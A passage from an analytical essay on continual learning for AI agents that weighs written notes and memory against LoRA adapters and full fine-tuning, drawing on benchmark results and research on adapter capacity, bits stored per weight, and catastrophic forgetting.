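In the classic version of the test, the model learned to call software tools (ToolUse), then to do calculations from financial reports (FinQA), then to answer multiple-choice biology questions (SciKE-Bio). Each stage had 500 training examples.

The prompt methods improved quickly but didn't keep their gains. GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then fell nearly back to where it started while GEPA adapted to biology. ACE followed the same pattern, though it seemed slightly steadier. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDPO came close, finishing above its starting score on finance and biology and keeping tool use at around 55–60%. The two compression methods stayed flat or got worse.

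*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings. That seems too strong for this test, because the prompt methods carried a single text from stage to stage and could overwrite the finance advice with biology advice. A sensible agent would keep separate finance and biology files and open whichever it needed. The scoring may also have exaggerated the loss of finance skill. Any answer in the wrong format scored zero, and the finance task required a number in a box while the biology task required a letter between tags. If the biology stage left the prompt requiring tagged letters, the model could fail a finance question it could still solve.

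GEPA's gain is therefore at least as informative as its drop. Rewriting a frozen model's instructions was enough to improve its finance performance substantially, and a developer who had saved the finance prompt could have restored it in seconds. However, keeping a separate prompt for each job wouldn't produce forward transfer, and the agent would have to choose the right prompt when a job came without a label.

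The test also doesn't show that learning needs more than an adapter. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO all updated every weight here. Only Cartridges trained an add-on and left the base frozen, and it was designed to compress text, not to teach skills. SDFT's success is evidence that training weights works better than rewriting one prompt, but a LoRA adapter trained the same way might have done just as well.

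### Changed facts and faint patterns

The next test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. For each of three periods, the model learned from 500 changed facts, and the researchers also tested it on unchanged facts to see whether the learning had damaged its other knowledge. They scored the overlap between the model's answer and the right one from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had shown strong retention in the first test, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts. GRPO produced a small average gain without that damage.

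Much of this was an artefact, because many of the "changes" were reformatted entries or reordered lists. When the researchers removed those and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but most of the learning disappeared too. Most methods did no better on changed facts than the untrained model, though SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last period, against 0.17 without training. None of the eight methods looks facts up in a database, as a company would with facts that change every month. The test is therefore better evidence against training facts into weights than it is evidence about memory.

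The third test ought to be the hardest for notes. The model read the annual reports that American companies file with the stock market regulator and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports a year, from 2015 to 2020. Whatever pattern exists is faint and appears only across a great many reports, so an agent can hardly notice it and write it down. GEPA produced general advice of the kind found in any finance textbook, and its accuracy on later years fell. ACE did better on past years but also failed on later ones. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between roughly 55% and 58% on both past and later years.

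This result fits the idea that weight training can pick up patterns nobody can put into words, but the evidence is weak. Each year's test set held only 50 reports. SDFT's last future-year score must be for 2020, so 62% would mean 31 correct answers, when guessing would give about 25. SDFT also stayed at around 50% on the years it had already trained on. It would be odd for a real skill to appear only on unseen years, and the gap may partly reflect which shares happened to rise in 2020. GRPO, which had coped best with changed facts, did badly because noisy scores rewarded wrong answers, so weight training doesn't automatically pick up a faint pattern.

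### Chains of actions in an email program

The study's last test is the closest to a job. An agent uses a web browser, mostly in a copy of Gmail, to do tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For example, it might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email. A program checks the mailbox after each step, and the task succeeds only if every step does.

Both text and training helped here. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B at every chain length, with the biggest gain on three-step chains, from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B couldn't complete any chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful runs. It then completed 40.0% of three-step chains, 20.0% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

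These figures don't show which method is better, because the playbook and the fine-tuning went to models of different sizes and used very different amounts of experience. The playbook drew on some 25 to 30 of the agent's own chains, while the smaller, fine-tuned model had 1,360 successful runs from its teacher for three-step chains alone. A new employee's experience looks much more like the playbook's. However, the researchers kept no separate chains for testing the playbook, so part of its gain may be recall.

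Unlike the other tests, this one used a LoRA adapter of rank 32 for fine-tuning. The gains in the only part of the study that resembles office work therefore came from a written playbook and a small adapter. This weakens the study as evidence that agents must retrain all their weights.

### A programming language the model has never seen

A company's private tools make a good test of learning at work, because the base model can't have been trained on them. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at C3 AI, a business software company with its own language for defining data and business logic. They tested models on 97 programming tasks from the company's work. In each task, the model was given an empty function with a description and had to write code that passed the tests.

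| Approach | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| The same models as agents, with tools and skills for the platform | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's own 27-billion-weight model | 74% | Under 1 second |

Narwhal is an open model that C3 AI trained further on its private code and then improved by reinforcement learning. The search found relevant documentation, but the models did no measurably better with it. This resembles Patel's example of the saxophone pupil who has the notes but still can't play.

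But the agents in the second row also had frozen weights, and they passed more than five times as many tasks. They could look things up repeatedly and use the platform's tools, which seems to have made up for most of their lack of fluency. The gap between them and Narwhal was about 13 of 97 tasks. The larger difference is in speed. A programmer waiting for the editor to complete a line can't use an answer that takes two minutes, however good it is.

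C3 AI sells this kind of technology and wrote the benchmark, and both frontier models have since had stronger successors. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't report giving the agents notes from earlier tasks, so they tested reference material and tools more than memory of experience. They also don't say whether Narwhal's training changed all its weights or only an adapter. Their case supports the claim that some work benefits from weight changes, mainly because it has to be fast, but doesn't show that small adapters are too small for that work. Narwhal is also one model that serves several products, so even this training doesn't give any user a copy with its own weights.

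### How well agents learn from their own record

Unlike these tests, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tracks leading models as they learn from their own experience. It has six series of tasks, reviewed by experts in each field, and each series has a hidden structure that the agent can discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

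A good score might simply reflect a strong model, so the benchmark runs each system again with its memory wiped after every question. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60. The best system in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history, 7.8% with a notepad, and only 8.6% with an ACE playbook, which cost more than three times as much to run as the full history.

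The full history contains everything that went into the notes, so if a model does better with the history than with its own notes, it left out something useful when it wrote them. Asawa and colleagues found that agents generalised from accidents and held on to early conclusions after feedback had shown them to be wrong. These are failures to write and revise notes well, so they don't show that text can't hold the lesson. The longest series has 120 tasks, though, and a year of work would not fit in the context, so keeping the full history isn't a lasting solution.

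Some memory software already does better than a notepad. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* in late November, GPT-5.4 gained 22.4% with Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and 18.9% with its full history. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 24.1%, with either Claude Code or its full history. These figures differ somewhat from those in the paper. All twelve systems ran on models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

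The paper's top system learned most clearly when forecasting furniture sales and when maintaining a map of radio channels, including those of transmitters that had gone silent. What it had to learn about the channels was more or less a list. The system gained very little when playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, estimating survival from inconsistent medical studies, or fixing bugs in a shared codebase. The codebase result may partly reflect Amodei's point that a model can read the code again, which leaves less for memory to add. In the medical studies, spurious correlations seem to have misled every system. The benchmark included no system that updates its weights and has no human scores yet, so nobody knows whether training would have helped where notes did not.

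Letta describes the same weakness in products. It reports that models are very good at using context but don't reliably write notes that will be useful later, so a long-lived agent's memory can decay. Letta's answer is to use reinforcement learning to train models specifically to manage memory. This would change the weights, but a developer can make that change once for everyone.

### Which lessons fit in notes

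Text works well for storing facts about a workplace, a user's preferences, exceptions to a rule, and procedures that somebody can write out step by step. It is better than weights for lessons that change often, that a person needs to check, or that come from a single correction. The Gmail playbook suggests that text can also store some practical know-how, at least for short tasks.

It is a poor place to store skills the agent must use instantly or thousands of times a day, and C3 AI's figures are the clearest evidence for training those skills instead. It probably also fails for patterns too subtle to put into words and for large sets of interdependent lessons, but the evidence for both is weak. Patel's video editor is one of these uncertain cases. A person can tell an agent to cut long introductions, but perhaps can't explain how to sense that an audience is getting bored. None of these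 experiments ran long enough or used an open-ended enough task to find out.

The second premise is therefore likely to be true as stated, since it requires only one valuable skill that doesn't fit in notes. For the argument to hold, the skills that don't fit in notes must also be valuable enough to justify the cost of training and too large for a small adapter to hold.

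## How much a small adapter can learn

The argument's third premise is that small adapters can't learn the skills that notes leave out. An adapter might fail because it has too little capacity, or because training doesn't turn that capacity into skill. Capacity is easier to measure, and even the smallest LoRA adapter seems to have far more than one agent needs to learn from its own scored work. It is less clear whether training uses that capacity well, and the newest comparisons report conflicting results.

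### Adapters fall behind when the data outgrow them

Biderman, Portes and colleagues made an early case against small adapters in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on programming and mathematics. One set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or web text. By the end of training on code, the best adapter (rank 256) solved 22.4% of a set of short programming problems. Full training reached about that score after only 4 billion tokens and finished at 26.3%.

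In other runs, the model learned from a much smaller set of questions and answers. The rank-256 adapter matched full training on programming in these runs, with both scoring just under 50%, while a rank-16 adapter scored about 36%. A small adapter was therefore clearly worse than full training in both settings, and a large one was worse only with the larger dataset.

Thinking Machines' explanation, published in September 2025, is that an adapter keeps up with full training until the data contain more information than the adapter can hold. The company trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction-following and reasoning examples, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. It searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each condition, and measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next token. High-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full training. Low-rank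 adapters did too at first but then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. They kept learning after that, but less from each further example.

Kirkby and O'Neill (2025), in *Practical LoRA Research*, found much the same on a task closer to a job. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models commercially, and they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model as a clinical scribe. With 1,000 examples, rank made no consistent difference to output quality. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind, while rank 8 and above still matched full training. Their rule of thumb is that the number of examples an adapter can learn from grows in proportion to its rank, so if a rank-1 adapter reaches its limit at 5,000 examples, a rank-16 adapter should reach its limit at about 80,000. The limit is gradual, however. In a run with 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank reduced the loss by a small and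 fairly constant amount.

Thinking Machines also found that an adapter's performance depends on which matrices it is applied to. Each layer of a transformer contains attention matrices, which let the model draw on earlier parts of the text, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each position separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices. But in Thinking Machines' tests, an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, and adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. Some older disappointing results may therefore be due to adapting the wrong matrices.

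Large batches, in which training averages over many examples before each update, also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank didn't help, probably because the product of two thin matrices is harder to adjust than one full matrix. This could matter to a laboratory that trains on many users' data at once, but it should matter less for a single copy learning from a day's work. Both methods did best with small batches anyway.

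### One bit per scored attempt

In Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning tests, an adapter's rank hardly mattered. On two sets of maths problems, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise. On a larger and harder set with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full training progressed almost identically. With both methods, the model learned to backtrack and check its own work.

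The company had expected this because a score contains so little information. It used policy-gradient methods, which learn from a single score at the end of each attempt. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the score gives it new information about what counts as a good attempt. If the score is simply right or wrong, it carries at most one bit, even if the attempt runs to thousands of words.

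One of the runs made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. Each attempt's score gives at most one bit of information, so the run provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter, with 3 million weights, has more than nine weights for each bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million scored attempts, so by the same reasoning its whole training provided at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that model's gains, but hasn't shown it.

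The argument has limits, some of which the company acknowledges. It covers methods that use a single score per attempt, and an algorithm that also learned to predict its surroundings might learn much more from each attempt. The argument also applies only to what the model learns about the scoring rule. An agent's attempts include outside text, such as error messages and customers' replies, which can also affect the updates.

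Reinforcement learning needs little adapter capacity partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* treats this as a drawback. If a model answers "21" to an arithmetic problem, the feedback shows that the answer is wrong, but not whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake. The alternative is to have a stronger model grade every token of the attempt. Patel's human editors also learned far more from a failed clip than the fact that it had failed. If agents start learning from feedback that detailed, they will need fewer attempts, but their adapters will have to store more information.

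### Measuring capacity in bits

Thinking Machines assumed that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, a figure from earlier work on whole models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity for adapters. Because a model can predict much of an ordinary sentence without having seen it, the paper used random sequences, which a model can predict only if it has stored them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048. Picking one item out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so each sequence contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

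After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode each sequence using the model's predictions. If a sequence now takes 204 bits instead of 704, the adapter has stored 500 bits of it. They added up the stored bits over the training set and tried larger sets until the total stopped growing. As a check, they tested sequences that were not in the training data and found almost no stored bits. The main results come from a base model with only 2.2 million weights.

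| What they trained | Trained weights | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Adapters are thus somewhat less efficient per weight than full training, especially at rank 1. Placement matters here too, since the MLP adapter stored about 50% more than an attention adapter of nearly the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter, although the attention adapter there was sensitive to the learning rate.

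Tan and colleagues then used a rank-4 adapter on the same Qwen model to compare supervised learning with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that favours higher-scoring attempts. Both raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 77% to roughly 95%. The supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO adapter stored about 57. Both amounts are a tiny fraction of the more than 4 million bits that an adapter of that size should be able to hold.

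They also planted secret codes that appeared only in the training answers. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code and so almost never earned a reward. For one code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 attempts and got at most ten right. An agent that learns only from scores would therefore struggle to learn an arbitrary fact, such as a client's reference number, however large its adapter, and would need notes or worked examples instead. But GRPO did store some answers in the addition task, where the model often produced the right one, so the one-bit limit doesn't prevent all memorization.

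### A year's work in an 8-billion-weight model

These measurements give a rough estimate of how much an adapter can hold on a model of practical size, such as Llama-3.1-8B. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million weights and can hold roughly 7 million bits, at 2.39 bits per weight. A rank-16 adapter has 44 million weights and can hold roughly 150 million bits, at 3.40 bits per weight.

An agent that completes 100 tasks a day and receives a pass or fail for each gets 36,500 bits of feedback a year. If it instead trains on 20,000 tokens of transcripts a day, it gets about 7 million bits a year, based on Thinking Machines' estimate that typical training text contains about one bit of information per token. A company might also want the model to absorb a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

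| Source of learning | Information | Compared with rank 1 | Compared with rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scored tasks a day for a year | 36,500 bits | 0.5% of capacity | 0.02% of capacity |
| 20,000 tokens a day for a year | about 7 million bits | about full | 5% of capacity |
| Corpus of 200 billion tokens | about 200 billion bits | about 28,000 times too large | about 1,300 times too large |

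At these rates, the scores would take almost 200 years to fill the rank-1 adapter, and the transcripts would take about 20 years to fill the rank-16 one. The corpus is far too large for either adapter. It is also too large for the base model, whose 8 billion weights hold only about 32 billion bits at 3.95 bits each.

The figures of 2.39 and 3.40 bits come from a model several thousand times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, so applying them to Llama is a long extrapolation. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen models with up to 1.5 billion weights give it some support. They stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per weight, and the amounts were still rising when training ended. For a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-weight model, Tan and colleagues use a more cautious 2 bits per weight and get 80 million bits, which would still hold more than ten years of the transcripts.

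The estimates for text are also upper limits on what the agent needs, because it can learn from its transcripts without memorizing every word. Most of the information in a transcript is detail that will never matter again. An agent that works all day could produce far more than 20,000 tokens, but much of that would be repetitive or easy for the model to predict.

The same arithmetic is consistent with the 2024 results. Biderman and colleagues trained their adapters on 20 billion tokens of code, equivalent to thousands of years of the transcripts in this example. A rank-256 adapter has about 700 million weights and could hold perhaps 2.4 billion bits, much less information than that code contains.

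Capacity is more likely to run short when a company pools what many agents have learned. A thousand agents, each contributing 20,000 tokens a day, would produce 7.3 billion bits a year, about 50 times what a rank-16 adapter can hold. But if the company trains all of this into one shared model, the model changes from version to version while its copies stay the same as one another. Limited capacity is a weak reason to abandon small adapters for a single copy that learns from its own work.

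### Enough room doesn't guarantee skill

An adapter with enough capacity for a lesson may still learn it slowly, or learn something that works only on the training examples. Even memorization depends on more than capacity. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B to memorize a phone book. A rank-32 adapter reproduced 47.0% of the entries exactly after ordinary training, and 96.1% when training concentrated on the tokens the model had not yet learned.

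Ordinary training reduces the average loss, which can be close to zero even when the model hasn't learned a few tokens. Getting one of those tokens wrong can then make everything after it wrong. So when a small adapter fails, the cause may be how it was trained rather than its capacity.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two models, each with 400 million weights, trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At the usual learning rates, full training beat a rank-16 adapter by 2 to 3 percentage points. For one of the models, the researchers also chose both learning rates by the same search, and the gap disappeared. What the adapter was trained to write made a bigger difference. Training it to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict added 4.0 points, while training it to write a meaningless sentence of the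 same length added nothing.

### The case from workplace procedures

The most serious evidence against small adapters comes from *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen models on synthetic conversations to follow customer-service procedures with branches and loops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer and scored how well the Qwen agent carried out the procedure, from 1 to 5.

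| Procedure | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On the travel task, the adapted models nearly always ended the conversation, but often by skipping a decision or leaving out required information. A second judge also scored full training higher in every comparison, though by a smaller margin. On insurance claims, for example, it gave the rank-128 adapter 3.33 and full training 4.17.

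The smallest travel adapter, at rank 16, scored only 2.50, but lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason. It had 13 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could store about 13,600 bits for each of the 1,912 training conversations, which is surely more than a conversation about booking a trip contains.

Dennis and colleagues argue instead that the skill itself requires a high-rank change. They compared the weights before and after full training and found that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by its squared size. But this describes only the solution that full training found, and a low-rank solution may work as well. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning also changed the weights at full rank, but in Thinking Machines' tests, rank-1 adapters matched reinforcement learning that updated all the weights.

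The training settings may also have lowered the adapters' scores. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for the adapters and kept the scale γ at 2 for every rank, whereas Thinking Machines reduced it as rank increased, down to 0.25 at rank 128. Larger effective steps might explain why the travel scores fell at higher ranks, but not the poor result at rank 16, where both groups used the same scale. The adapters may also have overfit. The rank-32 adapter's predictions on unseen conversations began to get worse after three passes through the data, and training lasted for 20. The researchers selected the best checkpoint for full training but don't say whether they did so for the adapters.

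The procedure experiment's most useful finding may be that a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model follows a procedure more reliably. At its best, the rank-32 adapter predicted unseen conversations better than full training did, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.89, but it followed the procedure much less reliably. Thinking Machines' evidence on supervised learning consists of loss measurements, so it doesn't settle whether an adapter would learn a procedure as well as full training, even when the two predict equally well. A fair test would repeat the procedure experiment with properly tuned adapters. Until someone does that, this part of the third premise remains open.

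### Disagreement about very small adapters

The evidence on reasoning is more favourable to adapters, though researchers disagree about how small they can be. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters. Supervised learning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%. Reinforcement learning with 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from training the whole model, averaged over six sets of maths problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to the improvement from full training.

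It's doubtful that the model learned much new mathematics. The researchers suggest that it may already have had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. In another comparison, the paper uses a baseline from earlier work that puts the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, so the measured gain depends heavily on the test set-up. The Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as the Qwen models, which may already have been trained on similar problems. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which is specialised for mathematics, training 196 parameters gave an average score of 43.7%, against 59.5% for full training.

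*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea that reinforcement learning makes a fairly simple correction to what the model already does. The correction affects relatively few tokens, mostly where the base model was uncertain. To test how much adapter capacity the correction needs, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter to imitate the output probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning. If the correction is this simple, the success of tiny adapters on maths is weak evidence that they could teach a model an unfamiliar trade.

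In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) dispute even the success on maths. They used RLVR, which is reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, to train a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on about 17,000 maths problems, and averaged its accuracy over six tests. The model scored 40.5% before this training and the same with a rank-1 adapter. A rank-16 adapter gave 43.9%, a rank-32 adapter gave 42.5%, and full training gave 44.9%.

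That contradicts Thinking Machines' result for rank 1, but the learning rate may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues used the same settings for every method and tried lower learning rates but no higher ones. Thinking Machines found that adapters work best at about ten times the learning rate that suits full training. Yin and colleagues also found that rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points, so a difference of one or two points in their results may not mean much. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on AIME24, a shortfall of less than one problem out of 30.

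An adapter called DoRA had the highest score in Yin and colleagues' comparison, at 46.6%. There is reason to be cautious about such a win, because *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested ten LoRA methods and found that many of the apparent improvements over plain LoRA came from badly chosen learning rates.

With DoRA, a company could keep its adapters small and its base frozen and still lose the bound on the rank of the difference between two copies. DoRA trains a separate scale for each column of the matrix in addition to the low-rank change. Rescaling all the columns can change the matrix in every direction, so two copies with rank-16 DoRA adapters may differ at full rank rather than at rank 32 or less.

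An adapter and full training can also produce different models even when their scores are equal. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full training did. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models that fit a new task equally well can differ in how much they forget.

The closest test of on-the-job learning is *No Time Like the Present* (2026), in which agents train a small adapter while doing text-based household chores from ALFWorld. An agent periodically summarises its progress and trains the adapter on the summary. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the success rate from 51.4% to 54.3%, while putting the same summary in the prompt lowered it to 49.3%. On a 27-billion-parameter model, adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 came within two wins of each other out of 140 games, and rank 32 won six fewer than rank 8. These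 agents evidently didn't need a larger adapter, but a summary of one game contains little to learn, and learning from months of such summaries would be a much harder test.

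## Learning many things in sequence with one adapter

The capacity estimates suggest that an agent could learn from its own work for years before it filled a small adapter. But spare capacity doesn't prevent forgetting. The third premise could therefore still be true, because a small adapter with plenty of room might be unable to keep many skills at once.

### How one lesson damages another

A task's gradient records, for each trainable number, how fast the task's loss would rise if that number increased. Each training step moves the numbers a little way in the opposite direction. Suppose an adapter has learned an old task and now trains on a new one. If the two gradients are g_old and g_new, and η is the size of the step, one step on the new task changes the old task's loss by about

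−η⟨g_old, g_new⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If that sum is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises. (When the old task is fully learned, its gradient is close to zero, so the first steps do little harm. The conflict appears as the numbers move away from the old solution.)

Suppose an adapter has only two trainable numbers, and the gradients are g_old = (1, 0) for the old task and g_new = (−0.6, 0.8) for the new one. A step along −g_new with η = 0.1 lowers the new loss by 0.1 and raises the old loss by 0.06. A training method that accounted for the old task could drop the conflicting part of g_new and use (0, 0.8), which would lower the new loss by 0.064 and leave the old loss unchanged. But if the adapter had only the first number, the gradients would be 1 and −0.6, and every step that lowered the new loss would raise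 the old one.

A real adapter has millions of numbers, but it confines the change in each matrix to a few directions, so two skills are more likely to need the same ones. Full training can usually change the weights in a direction that doesn't harm the old task, but nothing steers it toward that direction, because the new task's gradient contains no information about the old task.

Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning*, searched the 1.37 million ways of choosing five tasks from a pool of 46 and picked three sequences whose gradients conflicted most. They trained rank-64 adapters on these and on two ordinary sequences. Their method, SLICE, estimates the old tasks' gradient from a sample of old data and starts each new adapter in a direction with the conflict removed.

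| Sequence | Points forgotten, ordinary LoRA | Points forgotten, SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed 1 | 14.7 | −4.0 (improved) |
| Opposed 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Opposed 3 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Ordinary 1 | −0.8 (improved) | 1.5 |
| Ordinary 2 | 9.8 | 5.7 |

In the third opposed sequence, ordinary LoRA averaged 26.3 points on each task just after learning it, but only 4.3 by the end of the sequence. The second opposed sequence caused almost no forgetting, though, and one of the ordinary sequences caused a good deal. Opposing gradients can evidently cause severe forgetting, but they don't reliably predict it. SLICE helped where forgetting was severe and made results worse where it was mild.

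### Geometry is a poor guide, and so is rank

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for predicting interference. It uses θ, the smallest angle between the sets of directions that two tasks' gradients cover:

forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β

On synthetic tasks the fit is nearly perfect, with α = 1.93 and β = −0.07. The formula gives about 0.41 at 30 degrees and 1.86 at 90 degrees, so tasks interfere more as the angle between them grows. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since gradients at right angles shouldn't interfere at all. Steele acknowledges this and suggests that more varied tasks may also have been easier to forget. On a real set of images, the simple correlation was in the opposite direction, at −0.51. The angle also can't distinguish two tasks that need exactly opposite changes from two that need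 the same change, because both pairs lie along the same line and have an angle of zero.

Steele's comparison of adapter ranks is more useful. Over ten image-classification tasks, adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 forgot 8.6%, 13.5% and 12.7%, respectively. Over five language tasks, they forgot 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8%. The differences are within the noise, but neither set of results suggests that a larger adapter forgets less. Giving each task its own adapter eliminated forgetting, because later training never changed the earlier adapters.

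### Adapters and full training over a series of tasks

Forgetting in adapters is a reason to use larger updates only if full training causes less forgetting, and the evidence on that conflicts. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on four language tasks in turn. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full training and 0.6 with a rank-8 adapter.

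Even so, the fully trained model had higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against the adapter's 59.5%. The adapter forgot little partly because it had learned less. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although adapters generally need a much higher one. In a further experiment, forgetting dropped sharply once Pandey froze more than about 95% of the weights, and training only the model's final classifier did about as well as LoRA. So freezing most of the model seems to be what reduces forgetting, whatever form the small trainable part takes.

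*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports the opposite result and proposes a mechanism. Any matrix can be broken down into directions ranked by strength. Full training slightly adjusts the directions the base already has, while LoRA tends to add strong new ones, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. A direction in the trained matrix counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity to every direction in the original matrix is below some threshold. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

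Intruders seem to cause forgetting as well as accompany it. The researchers took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned maths through a rank-256 adapter and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This undid a third of the forgetting and reduced maths accuracy by 0.1%. When they shrank original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting got worse.

On a single task, adapters still usually forgot less than full training. The result reversed when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the base model after each task and starting a new one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and adapters of every rank lost earlier skills faster than full training did, with the lowest ranks losing them fastest.

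The learning rate may explain much of the disagreement. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. At high enough rates, an adapter forgot more than full fine-tuning did, even when trained on only one task. Pandey's adapters learned slowly, so they had little chance to cause forgetting. Merging also matters, because it lets intruder dimensions from successive adapters accumulate.

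### Adapters use only part of their rank

Two skills might interfere less if they could spread out over an adapter's directions. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that ordinary training doesn't spread them very far. They measured effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the directions' strengths, with each strength expressed as a share of the total. Two equally strong directions have an effective rank of 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with a configured rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. The ratio of effective to configured rank fell as the configured rank rose, which may partly explain why larger adapters don't forget less.

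Sawada and Goyal then rewarded the adapter during training for using its directions more evenly. The training data mixed maths, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It improved from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training mixture. On Wikipedia text, which stood in for the model's older knowledge, it was 14.65 with the reward and 19.6 without. Full training of the same matrices gave 16.56, though it kept more of the model's ability on code. The tasks were shuffled together, so this is only indirect evidence about learning them in sequence.

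The experiment also complicates the intruder explanation. About 96% of the ordinary adapter's change lay along directions with no close counterpart in the base model, but the figure was 97% for the adapter that forgot much less. Most of the change from full training also lay along such directions. Perhaps only a few very strong ones cause the forgetting, which would fit with the finding that shrinking the strongest ones helps.

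### The part that adapters usually leave alone

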